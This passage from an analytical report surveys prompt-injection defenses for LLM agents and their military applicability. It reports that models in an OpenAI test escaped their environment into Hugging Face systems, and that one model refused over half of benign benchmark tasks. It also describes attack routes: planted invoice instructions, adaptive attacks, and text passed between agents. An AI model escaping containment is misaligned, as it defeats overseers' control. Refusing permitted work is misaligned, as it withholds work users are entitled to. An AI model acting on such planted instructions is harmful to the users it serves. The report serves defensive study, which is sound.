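2. An attacking model wrote a lower-ranking message that conflicted with the instruction, tried it on GPT-5-Mini and revised it several times.
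3. GPT-5-Mini answered the final version, the program scored its answers, and the training adjusted the model accordingly.

A model could score well on such exercises by refusing everything suspicious. The researchers therefore added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's average helpfulness score in safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

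Across 16 tests, the training raised the average share of cases in which the model respected the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%. The share of prompt injections it resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set, but only from 88% to 91% on an outside test, CyberSecEval 2. The training had only a small effect on the model's other abilities. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, while the share of chat answers that beat those of an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models' ranking of instructions proved brittle.

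### What a resistant model may leave out

In most injection tests, a model passes if it does not obey the planted text, even if it also discards text that the user needed. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,168 cases that distinguishes between these two behaviors. In one case, the user asks for every university named in a document, and the planted text is a question that mentions another university. A model that obeys the planted text answers the question, one that treats it as data adds the university to the list, and one that ignores it leaves the university out.

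Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of cases in which the model did not obey the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which it did not ignore the text. None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defenses scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, reached 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. SecAlign, a form of training against injection, raised the model's security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%.

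The better choice depends on how much harm each error does. With SecAlign, the share of planted texts that the model obeyed fell by 51.5 percentage points, and the share that it ignored rose by 25.5 points. If all such text were hostile, SecAlign would be worth using unless losing a passage did more than twice as much harm as obeying an attacker. But most text that looks like an instruction is harmless. If only one passage in 100 were hostile, and obeying the others did no harm, SecAlign would be worth using only if losing a passage did less than about a fiftieth as much harm as a successful attack.

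An invoice contains text that looks like instructions, such as payment terms, deadlines and requests to quote a reference number. A model trained to ignore such text may resist a prompt injection but pay late or omit the reference.

### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter is separate software that checks for signs of an attack. An input filter checks an email or web page before the agent's model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's answer or tool call before it takes effect. Of the 41 papers on defenses that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 11 proposed filters. Some filters ask a second LLM whether the text contains an injection. Others use a much smaller model trained to classify text, which is faster and cheaper.

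Filters are easy to add because the agent doesn't have to change. But many defenses reject an entire message or context when they detect a problem, so a false alarm about one sentence can stop a genuine invoice from reaching the agent. Only six of the 41 defenses work on individual segments or tokens. Checking can also be slow. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the agent took about three times as long with Task Shield, which uses an LLM to check whether the agent's actions serve the user's request.

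An input filter has a good chance of catching an instruction to forward the user's messages, because invoices don't normally contain one. The instruction to use a different account is harder to catch, because suppliers do change banks and tell their customers. The false invoice contains no instruction to detect. An output filter would find a correctly formed payment in all these cases, and could recognize the wrong account only by comparing it with a reliable record of the supplier's details.

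*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a filter makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to deceive two models instead of one, but says a filter is not guaranteed to stop every attack. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, objects more strongly to using AI to protect AI. He considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks a failure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. His standard suits an agent that can empty a bank account, but an inexpensive filter that stops most attacks is still useful if other defenses limit the damage from the rest.

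### Tests with attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the papers that introduced them had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

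Two of the defenses change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but attacks adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time. Defenses that train the model on known attacks also failed.

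These results show that the earlier tests were too easy, but they can't be used to rank the defenses because Nasr and colleagues tested different defenses on different tasks. Some of the 12 defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks rather than injections. The researchers allowed themselves large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defense, not how much effort it would take. An attacker with few attempts and no feedback would do worse.

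In a 2026 study, Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after its training. Participants could refine their attacks and earned a bounty for success. In a third version of the test, the trained model also acted as an output monitor, checking its own answers, and an attack failed if the monitor detected it.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks with a successful attack |
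|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with the monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Training and monitoring together reduced the share of tasks with a successful attack by about four fifths. The tasks were exercises such as keeping a PIN secret, so the result is weaker evidence about an agent that reads email. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished defense, and its success rate kept climbing, though more slowly with the monitor in place. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, an automated attacker also eventually beat even the most resistant Gemini model in a third of scenarios. Training and filters can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but no published test shows that they stop an attacker who keeps adapting.

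### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", does not depend on recognizing an attack. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Willison explains CaMeL with a request to find someone's address in an email and send that person a reminder. Applied to the invoice, it would work like this:

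1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software without an LLM, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text where the planning model cannot read it.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the account number and amount in a fixed format. This model has no tools.
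4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program calculates from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might allow payments only to accounts in the company's supplier records, and require the user's approval for any other account.

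An instruction to forward the user's messages has no effect, however it is worded, because the planning model never reads it and the program has no step for forwarding anything. The instruction to change the account can still work on the quarantined model, which may return the attacker's number. The policy then has to stop the payment, as it does with the false invoice. Without a suitable policy, CaMeL would pay the attacker in both cases.

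The DeepMind researchers pointed out that, in Willison's original design, an attacker could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the planning model would then use it without reading it. CaMeL adds the tags and policies to deal with this. However, somebody must write and update the policies, and strict ones produce frequent requests for approval.

### CaMeL's results and costs

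*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of the ordinary tasks. Later tests confirmed the security benefit but found a larger drawback. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent assigns work to several specialized agents. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, workplace chat and travel. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs containing an injection when no agent used CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent did.

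The average hides large differences between models. CaMeL reduced the rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, but made no difference for GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attackers who adapt.

On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which agents carry out multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better models seem to cope better with the restrictions. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write a program for data it has not seen, so the researchers had to add a full description of what each tool returns.

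These tests ran CaMeL without security policies, so they show only how well it protects the plan. They do not show how well policies would protect a value such as an account number, or how many more tasks the agents would fail under strict policies.

CaMeL's protection of single agents also does not automatically extend to groups. One agent may include text from a tool in the instructions it sends to another, whose planning model then treats that text as trusted. All the attacks that still succeeded in the AgentDojo tests used this route. Peters-Gill and colleagues blocked it by sending instructions and data between agents separately and having the interpreter keep them separate, after which no attack succeeded. On AssetOpsBench, the change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

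Usefulness is hard to measure because a model may behave differently on a benchmark than in real work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in the adapted AgentDojo, although no injection was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the benchmark with prompt injection, so it might refuse less often in a real office.

### Design patterns for narrower agents

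Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security guarantees with current models. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes and designing them so that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, cannot trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to do this, but each leaves the attacker some influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
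|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | The choice of action, through the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside material | The details of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
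| Dual LLM | The planning model refers to untrusted values by name without reading them | The values themselves |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Anything that remains in the context |

In their example of map-reduce, an agent has to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and the agent collects the files with a positive answer. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly included, as they could by submitting a fake invoice, but they cannot make the agent send them other files.

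Map-reduce works well here because the agent needs only a yes or no. Paying an invoice also requires an account number and an amount, so the model that reads the file has to return more information, and an attacker can falsify each piece. The guarantee therefore weakens as the agent needs more information from the document.

### When the task depends on what the agent reads

Strict separation works best when the user's request contains everything needed to plan the task. Wang and colleagues concluded that 34 of the 41 defenses they reviewed cannot support tasks in which the agent must choose its next action based on what it reads. Most of these defenses treat the user's request as the only legitimate source of instructions, so they block instructions found elsewhere even when the user has asked the agent to follow them.

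Suppose the email says that the supplier now accepts payment only through a website, where the customer must register and enter a purchase order number. An employee would follow the new procedure, but a planning model that cannot read the email has no steps for it in its program. The agent must then stop and ask the user, or the developer must let the planning model read the email, which exposes the model to any injection it contains.

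Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that a CaMeL program can contain branches, such as paying an invoice if it matches a purchase order and asking the user if it does not. Untrusted data can decide which branch the program takes, but cannot add a new one. Wang and colleagues, who did not test CaMeL, are therefore slightly too strict in classing it among the defenses that support only fully specified tasks. Branches help with choices that the planning model can foresee, though an attacker who falsifies the data can still send the program down the wrong branch.

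The defenses that Wang and colleagues did test show the same conflict. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, was best at stopping attacks that switch the agent to another tool. But with Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when nobody was attacking. The agent also ran about a fifth faster than an undefended one because it refused many tasks early. Defenses that only marked or reworded the text kept the agent about as useful as before but gave little protection.

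As the AgentPI results showed, none of the tested defenses reliably protected a copied detail such as an account number.

### Limits on the agent's power

Limiting what an agent is allowed to do can reduce the damage even when an injection succeeds. The basic rule, called least privilege, is to give the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that pays invoices does not need an email tool, and without one, an injected instruction cannot make it forward the user's messages by email.

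OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to issue credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task, and to have the affected system check each request separately. It also gives an example in which permissions alone are not enough. An agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorized it to commit the company to a new contract. OpenAI therefore recommends defining the agent's authority by its task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it.

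Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test of when an agent needs supervision. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads email from strangers, uses the company's financial system and sends money. The company could let it read only invoices from known suppliers, but this fails if an attacker takes over a supplier's email account. The agent could also prepare payments for an employee to release. Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still give its user false information,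 and that people may click through a warning without reading it.

An employee who compares the account number with the supplier's record can stop both the altered payment and the false invoice. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and even experts make such mistakes. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. A company can reduce the number of approval requests by asking only when the account is new, the amount is unusual or the payment creates a new commitment.

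Limits on running time and spending address injections that could put an agent out of service by trapping it in an endless loop. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 41 defenses they reviewed protects availability. OpenAI recommends enforceable limits on how long an agent runs and how much work it passes to others.

OpenAI recommends keeping records that connect the person who assigned a task with the agent, its action and the effect, so that people can investigate an attack afterward. An accountant who discovers one stolen payment could use these records to trace it to the email that caused it and look for other stolen payments. Some actions can also be reversed, which is known as rollback. For example, a company can undo an edit to a file if it kept the earlier version. OpenAI warns that payments and disclosures of protected information are much harder to undo. A company that wants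 to be able to cancel a fraudulent payment has to arrange this beforehand, for example by holding any payment to a new account for a day.

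## Do civilian defenses carry over to military command systems?

Civilian defenses will probably carry over best where they limit what an agent can access or change, and poorly where they depend on keeping hostile text out, staying connected to a supplier or undoing mistakes. Searches found no public test of these defenses on a military command system, so the judgments below are inferences from civilian tests, official requirements and how each defense works.

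### The Five Eyes guidance

The most detailed official advice on agents is guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and its introduction names the defense sector. The agencies sort the risks into five kinds.

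| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its credentials | Minimum access, a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire |
| Design and configuration | The system checks a permission once at startup and keeps relying on it | A new check for every request, barriers between groups of agents |
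| Behavior | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way or follows a planted instruction | Adversarial testing, input filters, human approval of high-impact actions |
| Structural | An error or a malicious tool affects other connected agents | Approved lists of tools, isolation, limits on computing use |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent or decision caused an outcome | Complete logs that agents cannot alter, a named person responsible for errors |

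Some of these failures can happen without an attacker. An agent told to maximize a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require a restart.

The agencies illustrate the risks with hypothetical cases and give no test results for the controls. They acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

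The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but the US Department of War plans to go much further. In January 2026 it described its Agent Network project as supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department launched the project in June with a press release that had "targeting" in its title.

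The National Security Agency (NSA), which co-wrote the guidance, belongs to the same department. On 30 April the NSA (2026) encouraged organizations that use agents, "including those in the defense sector", to adopt the recommended protections. Searches found no official explanation of why the department's plans differ from this advice.

The guidance is not binding, so the department does not have to explain. A list of targets based on secret intelligence is clearly sensitive even if commanders make every decision, though officials could argue that the commanders' role makes Agent Network low-risk.

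The guidance itself supports a better argument, that the department could use agents for targeting once they had proved reliable on safer work. The agencies recommend that several agents and a person approve any high-stakes action, so they evidently expect some agents to take such actions. They also advise organizations to begin with low-risk tasks, and in a notice on 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organizations to do so before expanding agents' autonomy, privileges and scope. However, the department has published no results from a trial of agents on safer work.

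### Which defenses carry over

| Defense | How well it should carry over | Main public basis |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Well for actions, less well for reading | Official advice |
| Agent identities and logs | Well, with delays for disconnected units | Official advice and Army requests |
| Classification labels | Well against leaks, badly against planted text | Formal rules older than LLMs |
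| Filters and model training | Uncertain | Civilian tests |
| Planning before reading | Well for routine requests, badly for open questions | Civilian tests |
| Barring untrusted text | Badly in intelligence work | Inference from the task |
| Frequent updates and cloud monitoring | Badly on isolated networks | Army questions to suppliers |
| Pausing for approval | Badly at high speed | Experiments outside the military |
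| Rollback | Well for software settings, badly for physical acts | Inference from the kind of action |

Least privilege carries over because ordinary software enforces it outside the model. An agent with no tool for issuing orders cannot issue one, whatever it has read. Armed forces already restrict access by rank and clearance, and Freestone recommends that the Australian Army apply the same restrictions to agents.

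Limiting what an agent can read is harder, because an agent used for intelligence analysis may need to connect reports from many sources. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2, the Army's new command platform, brings together more than 40 applications. Someone would have to decide which of these applications each agent may read and which it may change.

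The agencies also recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic key and keeping a registry of approved agents, so that systems can refuse unlisted agents. The US military already issues digital certificates to its staff. In June 2026 the Army, working through the University of Arizona Applied Research Corporation, asked companies about software that intelligence analysts could use to build agents on classified networks. *Request for Information (RFI): Agentic AI Platforms for Army Intelligence* covers these certificates, approved lists of tools, audit logs and defenses against prompt injection. The request does not commit the Army to buying anything, but it shows that Army intelligence is considering these controls.

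Identity checks can detect an outsider posing as an approved agent, but not an approved agent that has been manipulated by planted text, because that agent still uses its own valid key.

Lieutenant General Eubank said that Army Cyber Command treats each agent "just like a human operator", as Lawrence reported. This makes sense for access, since a new operator and a new agent can both start with few permissions. It makes less sense for judging reliability, because a hundred copies of one agent share the same weaknesses, while a hundred operators are unlikely to all fall for the same trick. The Five Eyes agencies also caution that rules made for people do not always work for agents.

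Logs should be as useful to military investigators as to civilian ones. The agencies advise organizations to keep agents from writing to their own logs and to require a person to approve any log deletion. Units that lose their connection are harder to oversee because their logs may not reach investigators until the units reconnect. In its request, the Army asks suppliers how their products would handle this.

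### Secrecy labels and trust

Armed forces label documents by secrecy, and computers can enforce those labels with formal rules. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE gave these rules a mathematical form in the 1970s, in work for the US Air Force. Let *L*(*s*) be the clearance of a program *s*, and *L*(*o*) the secrecy label of a file *o*. The two main rules are:

- *s* may read *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*o*)
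- *s* may write to *o* only if *L*(*o*) ≥ *L*(*s*)

The reading rule stops a program with a secret clearance from reading top secret files. The writing rule stops a program working at the secret level from copying what it reads to an unclassified file.

These rules could protect agents well against leaks. In tests by Dong and colleagues, written privacy rules did not reliably stop models from disclosing protected details. Software that enforces the writing rule does not depend on the model's behavior, so it would block a leak to a lower level even if the agent had fully accepted a planted instruction. Nobody has published a test of this with a military agent.

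The drawback is that an agent working at the top secret level can write only to top secret files. If a unit needs a summary at the secret level, a person or a trusted program has to check it and lower its label. A command whose users have different clearances could run a separate agent for each level instead of putting all users' material in one agent's context. In its request, the Army asks suppliers about "classification-aware access control" for agents that search documents.

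The Bell–LaPadula rules do not keep planted text out. They allow a program to copy a web page onto a secret network, along with any instructions planted in it, because moving text to a higher classification level reveals no secrets.

Kenneth Biba, also of MITRE, reversed the rules later in the 1970s to protect integrity, which here means how far a command can trust a program or text. If *I* stands for the level of integrity, Biba's strict rules are:

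- *s* may read *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≥ *I*(*s*)
- *s* may write to *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≥ *I*(*o*)

A program that drafts orders therefore cannot read untrusted web pages, and a program that reads them cannot change an order. The two kinds of label can classify the same text differently, as the examples below show.

| Text | Secrecy | Integrity | May an agent that drafts orders read it under Biba's rules? |
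|---|---|---|---|
| Published field manual | Unclassified | High | Yes |
| The command's own operation plan | Secret | High | Yes |
| Intercepted enemy message | Top secret | Low | No |
| Social media post | Unclassified | Low | No |

A secrecy label reflects how much harm disclosure would do, not who wrote the text or whether an agent can safely read it. For example, an intercepted message written by the enemy may be top secret because the enemy would change its codes if it knew about the interception.

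A command could not apply Biba's strict rules throughout, because its planning agents could not then read anything that came from the enemy. Biba also described a looser version in which a program may read untrusted text but then drops to that text's integrity level. CaMeL's tags apply a similar principle to individual values.

Under the looser version, most of an intelligence staff's products, including any target list, would end up with a low integrity level. Someone would have to check each product before raising its level. Human review would therefore still be necessary, but integrity labels could show the reviewer which parts of a recommendation depend on the adversary's words.

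Intelligence staffs already have something close to an integrity label. NATO members grade the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. But these grades are estimates of whether a report is true, and a report that accurately quotes an enemy document can be true and still carry a planted instruction.

### When the enemy's words are the subject

An intelligence staff cannot bar untrusted text, because reading what the enemy writes is part of its job. Filters and model training are less restrictive, but intercepts could cause problems for them too. For example, an input filter that looks for instructions might reject an intercept because it contains an enemy commander's orders to troops, which may be what the analysts most need to see.

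A model trained to disregard instructions in its sources might leave an intercepted order out of its summary. Hermon and colleagues found this kind of loss on civilian material, and it could be larger or smaller on military material. An armed force could measure it by testing the model on old intercepts whose meaning its analysts already know.

Designs such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's steps before it reads untrusted data, should work for requests with predictable steps, such as adding up the fuel held by several units. They are poorly suited to questions such as whether an enemy is preparing to attack, because each answer affects what the analyst must look up next. CaMeL made agents fail more tasks on a benchmark of civilian professional work, and nobody has published a comparable test for intelligence work.

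### Isolated and disconnected networks

A civilian supplier can use the cloud to watch for attacks and send every customer an improved model. On an air-gapped network, the supplier may see none of the traffic, and somebody has to bring each update in from outside. In its request, the Army asks suppliers how they would deliver software and model updates to such networks.

Freestone proposes that the Australian Army freeze its models when it deploys them, because a model that keeps learning from its users is harder to audit. But a frozen model keeps its weaknesses, even after its supplier releases a more resistant one. One compromise would be to change models only after testing each new version, while updating filters and permissions more often.

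Units in the field may also have a weak connection or none at all. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that a central service check an agent's identity and permissions for every request. A disconnected agent cannot reach that service, so it must either stop or rely on permissions it received earlier. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an attacker uses outdated permissions of this kind to reach customers' accounts.

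These units may also have to use smaller models. The Army asked suppliers how small a model their products could run on portable hardware, and how much performance would suffer. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Google's lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash was much easier to manipulate than Gemini 4 Argon. If military models differ in the same way, the units with the least outside monitoring could also have the most easily manipulated agents.

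Isolation can fail as well. The Australian Signals Directorate's July notice described an OpenAI test in which models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such behavior, so the incident does not show how often a deployed agent would break out. But it suggests that a closed network needs timely security updates to contain a capable agent, and closed networks tend to receive updates late.

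### Speed and reversal

The Five Eyes agencies recommend human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences. Approval becomes a weaker check when people have only seconds or minutes for each decision. A command can reduce the number of approvals by requiring them only for actions that are hard to reverse, but these include strikes.

The agencies also advise organizations to set up agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. In an office, stopping usually does little harm, such as making an invoice late. During an attack, it may leave a unit without warnings or plans. An adversary who cannot steer the agent might therefore try to confuse it enough that it stops.

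Rollback can undo changes to a command system's maps, plans and databases. It cannot call back a shell that has been fired, or erase an enemy's knowledge of where a unit went because of a false report. A commander can sometimes delay a strike to leave time to cancel it, but a mobile target may move away in the meantime.

The agencies want organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security methods mature. The department, by contrast, promotes Agent Network partly for its speed.

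### Project Griffin's safety features

Project Griffin, the Army's plan for agents that defend its networks, is the best public example of how an armed force wants to apply these defenses. Its central software should work roughly as follows, according to the August solicitation as summarized in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*:

1. The software takes in security alerts from the Army's sensors.
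2. It separates real threats from false alarms.
3. If the activity meets a set threshold, the software acts through existing security tools, for example by blocking traffic or disconnecting a computer.
4. It opens or updates a service ticket to record the action.

Lawrence reported three further requirements. Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the "confidence thresholds" for different levels of response. They also need a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher response levels within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses commands the agents have sent to the security tools. These commands fall into seven groups, from temporary firewall blocks to repairs of software flaws.

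These safety features help much more if a manipulated agent disconnects a healthy computer than if it leaves an intruder alone, as the table shows. The table's assessments are inferences from the published requirements, since the Army has released no test results.

| Feature | If the agent disconnects a healthy computer | If the agent leaves an intruder alone |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | May prevent it, unless planted text also raised the agent's confidence | No help, and a higher threshold makes this failure more likely |
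| Audit trail | Helps investigators find the cause | Little help if the trail covers only actions |
| Kill switch | Stops further actions that are still pending | No help |
| Undo function | Reconnects the computer but cannot recover the lost time | Nothing to undo |

A simple calculation shows why one threshold would not suit every computer. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real attack, and *F* the harm from acting on a false alarm. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means:

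*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If ignoring an intruder on an office laptop would do nine times as much harm as disconnecting the laptop by mistake, the agent should act whenever *p*, the probability that the intruder is real, is above 10%. If mistakenly disconnecting a server that carries orders would do as much harm as ignoring an intruder on it, the threshold rises to 50%. The calculation works only if *p* is a sound estimate. The published summaries do not specify how the software should produce *p*, and an estimate from the LLM itself could change with the text the LLM reads.

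The Army asked for a ticket for every action, but an agent that dismisses a real alert takes no action, so this audit requirement would not cover the dismissal. An easy fix would be to record dismissed alerts so that people can check a sample of them. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another. Panoptic Junction, an AI tool the Army already has for identifying potential threats, could serve as a second check if planted text did not mislead it in the same way.

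Griffin also shows a conflict in the agencies' advice. They want a person to approve high-impact actions, yet the Australian Signals Directorate expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders. Much of that benefit comes from acting faster than a person can. Disconnecting a computer is easier to reverse than a strike, so automatic action is easier to justify in network defense than in targeting.

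In late October the Army announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). A World Wide Technology executive wrote that the company would connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. Each connection makes the agents more useful but also gives an attacker another possible way to reach them. The awards do not show that either company has built the safety features.

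### Borrowing from the language of command

In a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone describes all communication as an attempt by a sender to control a receiver's behavior without force. Human language developed among people who both cooperated with and deceived each other, and it leaves much unsaid. Programming languages remove this ambiguity, but it returns with agents because people command them in ordinary language.

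Armies have long had this problem with people. Freestone mentions the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, where soldiers misinterpreted a vague order with disastrous results. He suggests adapting several practices that armies developed to prevent such mistakes:

- **Standard formats.** NATO and US forces give orders under fixed headings: situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. Users could give an agent instructions in a similar form.
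- **Back briefing.** In readback, a soldier repeats a message exactly. In a back brief, the soldier explains it in different words, so the sender can see whether the soldier understood. An agent could do this before it starts a task.
- **Shared training.** Soldiers who know the same doctrine need fewer explanations. An army could train a model on its own vetted documents and teach its staff how to write clear instructions.

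Freestone bases his argument on research in linguistics, computer security and military history, and reports no trial of these practices with agents. He acknowledges that strict formats make agents less flexible, that back briefing slows them down, and that giving a model more information about an army's work means giving it access to more sensitive data.

These practices mainly prevent honest misunderstandings between a user and an agent. An agent could explain its orders correctly and then find a planted instruction in the first report it opens. A back brief just before an important action would offer more protection, provided that the software displayed the actual tool call, since the agent's own description of it might be misleading.

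Standard formats could help more if armies also used them for incoming reports. A field that accepts only a time, a number or a map reference cannot hold a planted instruction, although the enemy can still supply a false value. Intercepted conversations and captured letters do not arrive in such fields, so another model would have to extract the values, and planted text could influence that model.

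Freestone does not expect these practices to make agents safe for important military decisions. He argues that people have reasons to be honest that agents lack, and that an army cannot court-martial an agent. He would also prohibit agents from communicating with each other and keep generic or commercial models out of sensitive work. The US department would have to change its current practice to follow this advice, since Maven's users work with ChatGPT and Grok, and Agent Network includes software that coordinates several agents.
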